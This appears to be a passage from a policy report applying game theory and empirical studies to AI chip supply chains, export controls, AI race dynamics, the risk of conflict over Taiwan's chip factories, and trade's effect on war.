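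The joint threat makes the firm better off, because it can buy chips that nobody would otherwise have sold to it. In return, the hegemon can demand a higher price, a political favour or a restriction on dealing with somebody else, up to the point where the firm would do equally well without the arrangement. Clayton and colleagues give the example of American pressure on European firms to stop buying Huawei's telecommunications equipment. Such equipment is more useful when others use it too, so each European firm that dropped it made it less attractive to buyers whom the United States could not pressure directly.

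A firm deciding whether to comply considers only its own costs, while the hegemon considers the effect on the whole network. The hegemon can therefore make a large strategic gain with a threat just large enough to make individual firms comply. In a June 2026 follow-up, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger compare this with putting pressure on the target's government. A government is harder to exploit because it weighs costs that its firms ignore, but it can influence domestic firms that the hegemon has little power over. An AI supplier's government could face the same choice between threatening a few foreign cloud companies and negotiating with their government.

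According to Clayton and colleagues, the inputs that give a hegemon this kind of power are widely used, add a lot of value and have poor substitutes. Advanced chips fit that description well. But the model assumes that everyone is rational and has full information, so the hegemon knows exactly how much it can demand, the target always accepts, and the hegemon never has to carry out a threat. The model can therefore explain why countries make concessions, but a real cut-off must have another cause, such as a misjudgement or a supplier that wanted to deny access all along.

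### How defensive policies can leave everyone worse off

In the next model, from *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), countries prepare for coercion before it happens. Each government can first tax or subsidise its own firms' use of foreign and domestic inputs. The hegemon then makes its demands, backed by the threat of a cut-off, and production follows. As in the small game, the hegemon can take the difference between what a firm earns with the hegemon's input and what it would earn without it.

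They add economies of scale. The hegemon's service works better the more the whole world uses it, and each country's home alternative works better the more domestic firms use it. Their main application is financial services, but chip factories also have large economies of scale. When firms use the foreign service, the home alternative loses customers and becomes a weaker fallback. The hegemon therefore pushes foreign firms away from their home alternatives further than would be efficient, so that a cut-off would hurt them more.

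In an invented example, a country's firms earn 100 with the foreign service. With the home alternative, they would earn 40 if they had used it all along, but only 30 if they had neglected it. Once they rely on the foreign service, the hegemon can therefore take 70 and leave them with 30. Their government does better to ban the service in advance, which leaves them with 40. Every other government reasons the same way, so the hegemon ends up with no customers and no power.

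In the basic version of the model, Clayton and colleagues prove that each country would cut itself off completely. Every country then ends up worse off than if the hegemon had never been able to coerce anyone and the others had not needed to defend themselves. This loss comes from the combination of coercion and uncoordinated responses to it. A country that faces a coercive supplier would do even worse in this model if it did nothing, so its defensive policy is sensible.

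The hegemon can do better by limiting its demands. In the example, if it could bind itself to take only 20, foreign firms would keep 80 and their governments would have much less reason to ban the service. The hegemon would get 20 from each country instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove that a small enough demand, fixed in advance, makes both sides better off, and they interpret international organisations such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) as commitments of this kind. But they assume the hegemon can bind itself and do not explain how. They suggest that recent Chinese and American governments have become less committed to the old rules, and that other countries are spending more on economic security as a result.

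Complete separation is an extreme result that depends on the hegemon taking everything it can. In the more general version, governments usually retreat only partway. Actual trade has also shrunk much less than the basic model predicts. Fan, Wo and Xiang (2026), in *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization*, estimate that worsening political relations since 1995 had reduced world trade by about 5.3% by 2021, while lower tariffs had raised it by about 7.5%. Their estimate covers all effects of bad relations, so it does not show how much of the loss came from defensive policies.

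Clayton and colleagues also find that a little diversification can go a long way. If a hegemon controls a share *ω* of a country's foreign supplies of some good and withholds it, the effective price of foreign supplies rises by a factor of

[1 / (1 − *ω*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1)),

where *σ* measures how easily buyers can switch between different countries' versions of the good. For financial services they set *σ* at 1.78. With that value, losing 90% of foreign supplies multiplies the price by about 19, while losing 80% multiplies it by about 8. For goods and other services they use a value of 6, and the price rises by 58% or 38%. A second supplier with a tenth of the market is therefore most valuable where substitutes are poor and one country controls nearly everything.

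This is encouraging for a small buyer of gallium or AI chips, but less so for all buyers together, because the formula assumes that the buyer is too small to affect world prices. A foundry with 10% of the market might be able to supply one country that had lost access to TSMC, but it could not supply every country at once. Clayton and colleagues estimate that American power comes in large part from finance and Chinese power almost entirely from manufacturing. They acknowledge that these broad categories may hide China's control of rare earths and other minerals used in chips, and they do not estimate AI separately.

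### Export controls that backfire

A supplier that wants to weaken a rival, rather than extract a concession, has to consider how the rival will respond. Jiho Yoon, Jaeyoung Oh and colleagues modelled this as a game of export controls in *IEEE Transactions on Engineering Management* in 2026. According to the summary in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), they found that controls that are too strict can backfire because the rival speeds up its own innovation, while controls that are too lenient let the rival keep getting round them. In their model, the most effective controls are moderately strict, with carefully chosen enforcement and compliance costs that the exporting firms can bear.

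The fallback example shows how this can happen, though it is much simpler than Yoon and colleagues' game. Suppose the input is worth 100 to the rival, and a control blocks it with a probability that the supplier chooses. At 60%, the rival does not think a better fallback is worth 25, and it loses 36 in capability on average (60% of 60). At 70%, it invests in the fallback and loses only 14 on average (70% of 20). Even a perfect control would then reduce its capability by only 20. The stricter control leaves the rival's armed forces stronger, although the rival is poorer overall because it paid for the fallback.

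The result depends on how long the fallback takes to build. Until it is ready, the rival loses 42 on average under the stricter control instead of 36, so a supplier that wants quick results may still prefer that control. Experts disagree about how long a fallback would take for chips. Ansari cites one assessment that China is generations behind in EUV lithography and another that its domestic chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. If the rival has already decided to build its own industry anyway, the stricter control does not cause that investment, and relaxing it would not stop it.

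Controls can also reduce the supplier's own capability, since its firms lose sales that would have helped pay for research. In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) argue that American controls have both problems, because key technology still leaks to China while American firms have less incentive to invest. If they are right, the US government is accepting much of the harm that a strict policy would do to American firms without getting the policy's full effect.

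### Tradeable import certificates

If uncoordinated defence wastes the gains from trade, governments might agree on a cheaper way to be secure. Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, proposes a system based on the investor Warren Buffett's 2003 idea for balancing American trade. Governments already tend to state their aims as quantities, such as China's goal of meeting 70% of its semiconductor demand from domestic production. Kranz would let them trade freely as long as they meet such targets.

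In the simplest version, a firm needs one certificate for each unit of a strategic good that it imports, and earns one for each unit that it exports. Exporters sell their certificates to importers, so the certificate price works like a tariff on imports and a subsidy for exports. The government auctions some extra certificates, and their number sets the limit on net imports:

imports ≤ exports + extra certificates.

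Suppose a country uses 100 units of strategic goods, makes 60 under free trade and wants to make at least 80. The government auctions 20 extra certificates. Imports can then exceed exports by at most 20, so the country has to produce at least 80. The government does not need to know producers' costs, because the certificate price adjusts until the limit holds.

Kranz compares this with a game in which two countries each choose their own tariffs and export subsidies. If both care strongly enough about domestic production, the importing country still reaches its target exactly, but the countries trade at most half of the products. With certificates, it reaches the same target and the countries still trade every product. Because tariffs raise revenue and export subsidies cost money, governments that choose their own policies rely too much on tariffs, and each country ends up making goods for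 its own use that the other could make more cheaply.

Certificates also protect a country against partners that cheat. If a foreign government secretly subsidises its exporters, the certificate price rises to offset the subsidy, and domestic production stays at 80. This follows from accounting, so it holds whatever the foreign government does, provided that customs officers count imports and exports correctly. The importing country's own government is harder to restrain, because it would be tempted to add a tariff or to keep the income from certificates that exporters earned. Either would bring back the waste.

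In the full version, each country can give products and suppliers different weights. Imports from a reliable ally might earn certificates, while domestic production that depends on fragile foreign inputs might require them. This would suit chips, since those made in a domestic factory may still depend on Taiwan for packaging. To choose the weights, Kranz uses a bargaining model in which a rival threatens a trade crisis to win a concession. How much the rival can extract depends on which shortages would cause political trouble on each side, how reliable other suppliers are, how much the two countries trade and how strongly people object to giving in. Each country then adopts the least restrictive target that would prevent coercion.

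These are the right questions, but a government would still have to quantify the answers, and it could easily misjudge how a rival's public would react to a shortage. The system also works best for goods that a country can already make, but at a higher cost. Certificates could help keep an expensive gallium refinery in business, but limiting imports would not provide EUV machines to a country that cannot make them. Certificates would also be hard to apply to hosted models, because access to them does not pass through customs.

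## Models of an AI race and the exposure of Taiwan's chip factories

A country normally gains little by destroying a factory that supplies someone else. That changes if it expects a first-mover advantage, a gain that goes only to whoever reaches a capability first. A government that believes its rival is using a factory's chips to build a permanent military lead may want to stop production, even if doing so gets it no chips.

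In most models of an AI race, the prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Superintelligence is AI well beyond human ability. Nobody knows whether either would bring a lasting lead, but governments have to act before they find out, so their beliefs about this greatly affect the risk of war.

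### Preventive war and the commitment problem

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon gave the standard explanation for why the two sides don't make a deal instead, even though war harms them both. In his account, the side that is getting stronger cannot commit to keeping the deal.

Suppose that two states dispute something worth 100, and one of them, the rising state, is about to acquire much better AI. The other, declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War now is therefore worth 50 to the declining state (60 − 10) and 30 to the rising one (40 − 10), so any peaceful split that gives the declining state between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than war. But the new AI would cut the declining state's chance of winning to 10%. The rising state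 could then demand a new split and offer almost nothing, because fighting would be worth 10 − 10 = 0 to its opponent. It can promise today not to do this, but nobody could enforce the promise. The declining state may therefore attack now, even though both sides would have preferred a deal.

The declining state may already be the weaker one. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, and the same reasoning applies to China if it expects the gap to grow much wider.

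Sabotage can look like a less drastic solution. By damaging something the rising state needs for its AI, the declining state can delay the change in power without a full war, though its rival may treat the damage as the start of one. A chokepoint makes sabotage more feasible because a few factories are easier to disable than thousands of researchers and many data centres.

Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make the rivalry more stable. Her paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that Perry World House commissioned with the research organisation RAND. In the example, the danger lies in a long period when one side expects to fall behind and still has time to act, so shortening that period could help.

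### Root's sequence of games

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the rivalry between the United States and China as a series of games, each adding a complication. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Cooperation would give the two countries the highest economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. The payoffs below are invented to show this structure, with the American payoff first in each cell.

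| | China refrains | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States refrains | 10, 10 | 3, 12 |
| United States sabotages | 12, 3 | 5, 5 |

If China refrains, the United States gets 12 from sabotage and 10 from restraint. If China sabotages, the United States gets 5 from sabotage and 3 from restraint. China faces the same choice, so both countries sabotage and get 5 each, when they would have gotten 10 each if both had refrained.

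Trade could remove the dilemma with these payoffs. Suppose a country that sabotages a peaceful partner also loses trade worth 3. It then gets 9, less than the 10 it would get from restraint, so neither country has a reason to sabotage first.

Root next adds "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that might come with AGI breakthroughs. If these weapons raise the payoff for sabotaging a peaceful rival from 12 to 40, trade would have to be worth more than 30 to keep the peace. Interdependence that restrains two countries competing for small advantages can therefore fail to do so once they expect a decisive one.

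The second complication is repetition, which usually makes cooperation easier because a country that cheats today can expect retaliation tomorrow. Leave trade aside, and suppose that each country answers any sabotage by sabotaging ever after. Restraint is then stable if the chance of another round is at least

(*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*),

where *T* is the payoff for sabotaging a peaceful rival, *R* the payoff for mutual restraint and *P* the payoff for mutual sabotage. With the original numbers, this is 2/7, or about 29%. With wonder weapons, it is 30/35, or about 86%. A decisive weapon could also end the contest, so that the loser never gets to retaliate. This may be why repetition makes the rivalry less stable in Root's sequence, where it comes after the wonder weapons.

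A country may also attack pre-emptively, to beat an enemy attack that seems imminent, even if it doesn't hope to gain anything. For example, peace might be worth 10 to it, striking first −10 and being struck first −50. If it thinks the rival will strike with probability *q*, waiting is worth 10 − 60*q* on average, so it prefers to strike once *q* is above one in three. The rival can make the same calculation, so each side's fear makes it more likely to strike, which gives the other more reason to fear an attack.

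In the last version, Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries: misuse of AI, AI that does not do what its developers intended, and the spread of dangerous AI to others. These dangers can make cooperation rational, particularly against proliferation.

The games all have the same players but differ in what the players stand to win or lose and how often they meet. The games can therefore show which beliefs would make sabotage attractive, but not whether the United States and China will sabotage each other. The most damaging of these beliefs is the expectation of a decisive weapon.

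### How large a shared danger has to be

Abraham and colleagues use a simpler game, in which two identical countries each choose a baseline programme or an accelerated one with less attention to safety. Exactly one country develops AGI and gets *A*. The other gets *B*, which is above zero because it can adopt the technology later.

A simplified version shows what drives the result. Suppose that a country that accelerates alone is certain to win, that the odds are even if both choose alike, and that AGI from an accelerated programme costs both countries *C*, whoever builds it. If the rival stays at the baseline, accelerating gives *A* − *C* and restraint gives (*A* + *B*)/2. Restraint is better if

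*C* > (*A* − *B*)/2.

If the rival accelerates, the country gets (*A* + *B*)/2 − *C* by accelerating too and *B* − *C* by holding back. It suffers the danger, *C*, either way, so accelerating is the better choice however large *C* is.

With *A* at 100 and *B* at 20, the threshold for *C* is 40. If *C* is lower, both countries accelerate, although both would prefer that neither did. If *C* is higher, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do. This matches Abraham and colleagues' general finding that a high perceived cost makes cooperation more stable but does not guarantee it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the choice between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and calculates the costs above which a pause is in each state's own interest.

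Export controls can also raise this threshold as a side effect. If the losing country could buy or copy the winner's AI, *B* might be 60 instead of 20, and a danger of 20 would be enough to support restraint. Controls that would keep the loser from catching up lower *B* and make winning more important. A promise to share AGI after winning would raise *B* only if the other side believed it, and the winner would have little reason to keep it.

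*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker conclusion by comparing the race with a nuclear standoff. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

*V*\* = [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / π,

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of acting. If π is one half and *I* is 10, doubling *D* from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the necessary prize from 1,020 to 2,020. Fear of retaliation makes both sides careful. In the AGI race, by contrast, the model assumes that the loser can't retaliate and that waiting does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. *D* then disappears from the calculation, just as *C* did above when the rival was sure to accelerate.

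Both assumptions are doubtful. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. A country can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and it might notice an attempt to disarm it in time to act. A country that loses the race but keeps its nuclear weapons is not at the winner's mercy, so the first-mover advantage is smaller than the model assumes. Waiting does reduce the danger if the rival waits too. A reliable way for rivals to check on each other's AI projects could therefore matter more than further warnings about how bad a catastrophe would be.

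### Threatening sabotage to prevent a race

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to achieve AI dominance on its own, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres. No state would try, because each would expect this response. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the AI powers are already in this position. They also want governments to track advanced chips to keep them from terrorists, and to make more chips at home in case of a war over Taiwan.

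Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal in a RAND publication, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and a debate followed about whether the threat would work. A rival would first have to notice the project in time. IAPS thinks China probably would if AI took months or years to improve from its present level to superintelligence, although a sudden algorithmic breakthrough might take China by surprise.

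A rival that notices may still be unable to do much about it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, holds that the threat of sabotage isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. Even a sabotage campaign might only cause a delay. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a critic's post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this uncertainty with nuclear retaliation, which is nearly certain and would be devastating. A government might therefore risk being sabotaged even if it would never risk a nuclear war.

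According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), states could protect their AI projects so well against cyberattacks and other covert sabotage that rivals could threaten them only with missile strikes. Deterrence would then be dangerously unstable, because rivals would have no way to respond short of an act of war.

Taiwan's factories change the second of these arguments. Most American data centres are deep inside American territory, but the factories that make their chips are on an island within easy reach of Chinese conventional missiles. China could therefore damage American AI without nuclear weapons, though an attack on Taiwan would hardly be a limited step, since it could bring the United States into the war.

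In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose reducing the reward for such an attack. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Under their plan, the United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A rival would gain less from attacking a resilient supply chain. With good countermeasures, the United States would also have less to lose if the rival reached AGI first, so it would have less reason to launch an attack of its own.

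The strategy makes sense when nobody knows how AI will develop, because both measures are useful whether or not AGI arrives soon. Its weakness is the time it takes. A country can stockpile chips within a year or two if factories have spare capacity, but new factories take much longer to build, and a rival can notice them before they open.

### From silicon shield to target

For years, many people thought that chips protected Taiwan. They reasoned that China would not attack an island whose factories it needed, and that the United States and others would be more willing to defend it because they needed the factories too. Supporters called this the "silicon shield".

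Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that American export controls have weakened the first part of the shield. The controls have increasingly cut China off from the most advanced Taiwanese chips, so China would lose less if the factories stopped. The United States still gets nearly all of its leading AI chips from Taiwan. If Chinese leaders came to believe China was falling irrevocably behind, halting production in Taiwan could both slow American progress and advance unification.

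In this argument, Taiwan's chip production protects it from a Chinese attack as long as China would lose more from a stoppage than it would gain from the damage to its rival. If the gain is larger, chip production gives China a reason to attack. Export controls reduce the loss, and belief in a first-mover advantage increases the gain. As is often pointed out, the factories would soon stop working without foreign parts and servicing, but that doesn't remove this motive, because China doesn't have to capture them intact to damage its rival.

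*L* is still well above zero. The controls cover advanced chips, but Chinese manufacturers also buy many ordinary ones from Taiwan for cars, appliances and electronics that they sell abroad. The United States could raise *L* by letting China buy advanced chips again, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that the Trump administration had relaxed some restrictions by August 2025. But this would also strengthen Chinese AI, including military AI, so a government has to weigh the risk of a better-equipped rival against that of a more desperate one.

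Others describe the same danger. Rhodium Group, a research firm, expects a snowball effect in which harsher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, but admits that the effects of AGI on international relations are very hard to predict. These arguments about motives are plausible and resemble Copeland's account of Japan in 1941, but nobody has shown that Chinese leaders reason this way.

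### The factories in Arizona

The United States has tried to reduce its exposure by getting TSMC to build factories in Arizona. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report that the first advanced plant opened in late 2024 and in 2025 began making 4-nanometre chips, the kind used in Nvidia's AI processors. TSMC has committed more than $100 billion to further factories, packaging plants and a research centre.

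As of August 2025, chips made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging before American customers could use them. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to achieve meaningful independence before 2030. TSMC's record share of contract chipmaking in 2026 does not show whether dependence on the island has fallen since then, because that figure includes the company's output in every country.

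If Arizona made half of the processors that American data centres need but packaged none of them, a halt in Taiwan would stop all new supply once existing stocks ran out. If Arizona could also package its own processors, the same halt would stop only half of that supply. Most of the security benefit may therefore come only when the last essential step moves out of Taiwan.

This creates what Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call a shrinking window of opportunity. An attack on Taiwan would do the most damage to American AI before the Arizona factories can operate independently, so a Chinese government that wanted to slow American AI this way would have to act before then. Building the factories makes the United States safer in the long run but could increase the danger in the meantime.

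The Arizona plants also affect the other half of the silicon shield, because the United States will have one less reason to defend Taiwan once it can make its own chips. China would gain less by attacking the factories, but it might also expect weaker resistance. Which effect is larger depends on why the United States would fight for Taiwan. If chips are a minor reason, the new factories reduce Taiwan's protection only slightly.

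Cancelling them in response would be a mistake, because the window would then stay open indefinitely and the United States would remain exposed to earthquakes and blockades as well. Stockpiling finished chips is a better way to make the transition safer, because it immediately reduces the damage from a halt.

### An attack on factories works slowly

Chips already in data centres would keep working after an attack. Suppose the United States has ten units of AI compute and China has two. If an attack stopped all American growth while China's compute doubled every year, China would still need about 2.3 years to catch up. These assumptions favour China, which would lose its own supplies from Taiwan and probably face much tighter sanctions on chipmaking equipment.

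An attack on the factories would therefore be a poor response to an American breakthrough that seemed only months away, since the United States could finish the project with the chips it had. It makes more sense for a government that expects a race lasting many years and thinks it is losing. But such a government also has time to try building its own chip industry, smuggling chips, renting foreign compute or getting more out of the chips it has. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves put the best Chinese models only a few months behind American ones in 2025, despite the controls. A gap that small is hard to call irrevocable, unless Chinese leaders expect AI to improve so quickly near the end that a few months would be decisive.

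### Simulated crises

No country has ever attacked another to stop it from developing AGI, so researchers use role-playing exercises. In one called Intelligence Rising, players usually form four teams representing technology companies and governments such as China and the United States. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a full game takes four to five hours and that governments sometimes resort to military action when they fall behind. Some games also produce international agreements, though these do not always last.

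*Beyond human control* (2025) describes a session in Paris where twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played through a scenario set in 2026. About an hour in, the team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

This is weak evidence for Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's view. The moderator announced the increase in risk, so the session shows only that the people who run the game consider the link plausible. It would have been more informative if a team playing China had decided to invade without prompting.

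RAND's Day After AGI exercises explore how the US government might respond to a sudden development in AI. According to RAND, participants play members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on national security. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion as they diagnose a crisis and recommend what to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in a scenario called Two Moonshots, participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

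That result is closer to real evidence, because the participants chose their own recommendations. It suggests that belief in a first-mover advantage can push officials towards risky decisions, as the game models predict. But the belief may not be the cause, because people who already favour a hard line on China may also be more inclined to think that AGI will be decisive. The participants were also playing American officials, so their choices are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do.

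Exercises like these can uncover options that planners have overlooked and show which assumptions people argue about, but they cannot provide the probability of a war. The players lose nothing for bad decisions, they have hours instead of months, and the organisers decide in advance what information the players get. A more useful design would run the same Taiwan crisis many times, with chip controls in half of the runs, and leave the Chinese team free to choose. It would still measure the behaviour of players rather than that of the Chinese Politburo.

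### How much chips matter to Beijing

The strongest reason to doubt that chips will cause a war is that China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI race. The Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on unification. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick accept this and expect political considerations to remain most important to Beijing. They also mention other reasons for caution, including a weak economy, corruption scandals in the armed forces and a lack of recent combat experience. Chinese leaders may also consider AGI overhyped, since much of the country's AI effort goes into practical uses such as robotics.

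But a secondary motive can still decide a close question. Let *W* be the value to Beijing of attacking for every reason other than chips, after subtracting the expected costs of the war. With chips included, the total is

*W* + *G* − *L*.

Suppose chip controls and the AI race change *G* − *L* from −20 to +20. If *W* is −100, China stays at peace in both cases. If *W* is −10, the change leads China to choose war. People who emphasise politics and people who worry about chips can therefore both be right. They disagree mainly about how close Beijing is to attacking anyway, which outsiders can't observe.

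Chips might matter most to the timing of any Chinese attack on Taiwan. A government that intends to take the island eventually, but is in no hurry, could be persuaded to act sooner if it thought American AI would soon make that impossible. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point out that several dates fall close together: Xi Jinping's order for the armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, the Party Congress late that year, and elections in Taiwan and the United States in 2028. An order to be ready is not a decision to invade, and this one had more to do with Taiwan than with AI. But if Chinese leaders do come close to attacking, the fear of losing an AI race could be one of the things that persuades them to go ahead, and American reliance on Taiwanese factories would give them a way to act on that fear.

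## Statistical studies and calibrated models of trade and war

Theory alone can't show how strongly the prospect of losing trade deters a government from attacking, so researchers have looked for the effect in two centuries of records on trade and conflict, and more recently in models fitted to trade data. Most recent studies find that two countries are less likely to fight if they trade more with each other. They disagree about how large the effect is and whether it holds for dictatorships, and none measures trade in AI inputs separately.

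### Separating cause from effect

Wars between states are too rare for most statistical methods. Thoenig's survey of the field, *Trade in the shadow of war* (2024), counts fewer than 150 since 1815. Researchers therefore usually study militarised disputes, which include displays of force and limited attacks as well as wars. Since 1816 the average pair of countries has had such a dispute in about 0.14% of years, compared with about 1.9% for pairs less than 1,000 kilometres apart.

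Pairs of countries at peace trade more, but the peace may be causing the trade. Glick and Taylor, whose work Thoenig reviews, found that between 1870 and 1997 war cut trade between enemies by about 85%, and that trade took roughly ten years to recover. Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026), in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, find that tensions over sanctions also reduce trade substantially, while routine diplomatic quarrels have no effect.

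Other factors influence both trade and conflict, so a simple comparison of the two can mislead in either direction. It can make trade look too peaceful because friendly governments trade more and fight less, or too dangerous because neighbours trade more but also have more to fight about. The early studies disagreed. Solomon Polachek found in 1980 that mutual dependence reduced conflict, Katherine Barbieri found in 1996 and 2002 that trade increased it, and others found no effect.

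Thoenig gives less weight to these early results because most of them ignored lasting differences between pairs of countries. India and Pakistan trade little and clash often, while France and Germany trade heavily and live in peace, but this doesn't show what would happen if India and Pakistan traded more. Later studies compare each pair with itself at different times, which removes the influence of distance and old grievances. But better relations may still lead two governments to sign a trade deal and stop threatening each other in the same year.

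### Aeroplanes as a natural experiment

A researcher can get round this problem by finding something that affects conflict only through trade. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses improvements in aviation. From the 1960s, long-range jets and dedicated freighters made air freight cheaper. This helped some pairs of countries much more than others, depending on how roundabout the sea route between them was.

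*How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which the study's co-author Christopher Meissner helped write for the American think tank CSIS, gives two examples. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq travels about 14,000 kilometres, while the direct air route is under 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so aviation changed little for them. If trade promotes peace, relations should have improved more in pairs like Lithuania and Iraq than in pairs like Germany and Norway. Friendship between governments can't explain the extra trade that came with aviation, because it affects neither the shape of the continents nor the worldwide progress of aviation.

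The data cover pairs of countries around the world from 1962 to 2014. CSIS reports that when aviation doubled the trade between two countries, their probability of militarised conflict fell by roughly 30%. A 2% annual chance of conflict, for example, would fall to about 1.4%. The conflicts that occurred were less intense, and governments became less likely to regard each other as strategic rivals. The effects were largest in East and Southeast Asia.

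Feng and colleagues report that the result holds across different statistical specifications and after controlling for many other possible causes. They also tested it using a separate event, the Soviet Union's opening of its airspace to more foreign flights in 1985, which suddenly shortened the routes between Western Europe and East Asia. Trade between the affected countries rose sharply, and the researchers again found that trade reduced conflict. Slow trends can't easily explain what follows a sudden change at a known date. But Mikhail Gorbachev also came to power in 1985, and the Cold War soon began to wind down. These political changes would distort the result if they improved relations between Europe and East Asia more than relations elsewhere.

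CSIS describes the two tests as independent, but they share a weakness because aeroplanes carry people as well as goods. Söderlund (2020), in *The Importance of Business Travel for Trade*, studied the same opening of Soviet airspace and concluded that the cost of business travel accounts for about 85% of the barriers that make trade decline with distance. The likely reason is that trade depends on meeting face to face. Some of the reduction in conflict might then come from the meetings themselves. Thoenig cites related evidence from Vincent Vicard, who found that customs unions and common markets cut the chance of a dispute becoming a war by about two-thirds, even after he accounted for how much the members traded. If contact between people accounts for much of the effect, trade in chips will reduce conflict less than the 30% figure suggests.

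*The Ties that Bind* (Wesseler, 2024) also used air and sea distances and found that larger gains from trade led to closer political alignment. This supports Feng and colleagues' result, though the same doubt about travel applies.

The estimate may not predict the effect of decoupling, because aviation increased trade gradually and for commercial reasons, while decoupling is a deliberate act that the other side may regard as hostile. If doubling trade multiplies the risk of conflict by 0.7, reversing the estimate implies that halving trade would multiply the risk by about 1.4 (1/0.7). The true effect could be larger if the other side does see decoupling as hostile, or smaller if personal and business ties outlast the trade.

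### The fragmentation paradox

Feng and colleagues estimate an average for many pairs of countries. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, instead model one pair, the United States and China. Their central quantity is the opportunity cost of war, the consumption that a country would lose by going from peace to war:

*O* = log(consumption in peace) − log(consumption in war).

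For small losses this is roughly the percentage lost. The model then works as follows:

1. A dispute arises between two countries, for whatever reason.
2. Each leader privately learns how costly war would really be, all things considered. Hopes of victory or prestige can make it less costly than *O*, which both sides know.
3. Each leader announces a cost. If the two announcements add up to more than zero, there is peace, and the leader who announced the higher cost makes a concession worth half the difference.
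4. Otherwise the talks fail and war follows.

War always leaves the two countries worse off in total, so with full information they would always make a deal. But each leader has reason to understate the cost of war, because the side that seems readier to fight gets the concession. This does little harm if the true costs are high, but if they are low, the leaders' announcements can become incompatible, and the countries fight even though some deal would have been better for both.

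Let *O*₁ and *O*₂ be the two opportunity costs, and let η measure how widely the leaders' private information can vary. The model gives

average concession by country 1 = (*O*₁ − *O*₂)/2

chance of a peaceful settlement = [(*O*₁ + *O*₂)/η]², or 1 if the joint cost is at least η.

The difference between the two costs determines which country makes concessions, and their sum determines how likely peace is. Paradoxically, a country that decouples can therefore reduce both its concessions and its losses in a war while making war more likely. In an invented example, let *O*₁ be 16, *O*₂ be 12 and η be 30, all in per cent of consumption. Country 1 then concedes an average of 2% of consumption, and the chance of settlement is 87%. If country 1 decouples and the costs fall to 13 and 11, it concedes only 1%, but the chance of settlement drops to 64%, which makes war almost three times as likely.

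Mayer and colleagues put trade data for 1995 to 2020 into the model, including trade in parts and materials. They assume a conventional war that cuts each country's output by 13% and disrupts trade as much as past wars did. On these assumptions, the American opportunity cost of war with China peaked at 14.4% of consumption in 2014. Lost trade accounted for only about 1.3 percentage points of that, and damage to the economy for nearly all the rest. The calculation leaves out deaths and nuclear weapons, and including them would make lost trade an even smaller part of the total.

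Small changes in the opportunity cost of war can matter. According to the model, China made concessions worth about 0.2% of American consumption to keep the peace in the mid-1990s. These had disappeared by 2015 because the United States had come to depend more on Chinese goods. In a simulation that starts in 2018, raising the cost of importing Chinese goods into the United States by 25% lowers the chance of settling a dispute by about three percentage points. The opportunity cost falls for both countries, since China also loses part of its export market. In the podcast *The Safety Paradox*, Phillips and Méjean (2026) similarly estimate that a tariff increase of 20 points raises the probability of war by 2%. Both figures apply to disputes that have already become serious, not to the chance of war in an ordinary year.

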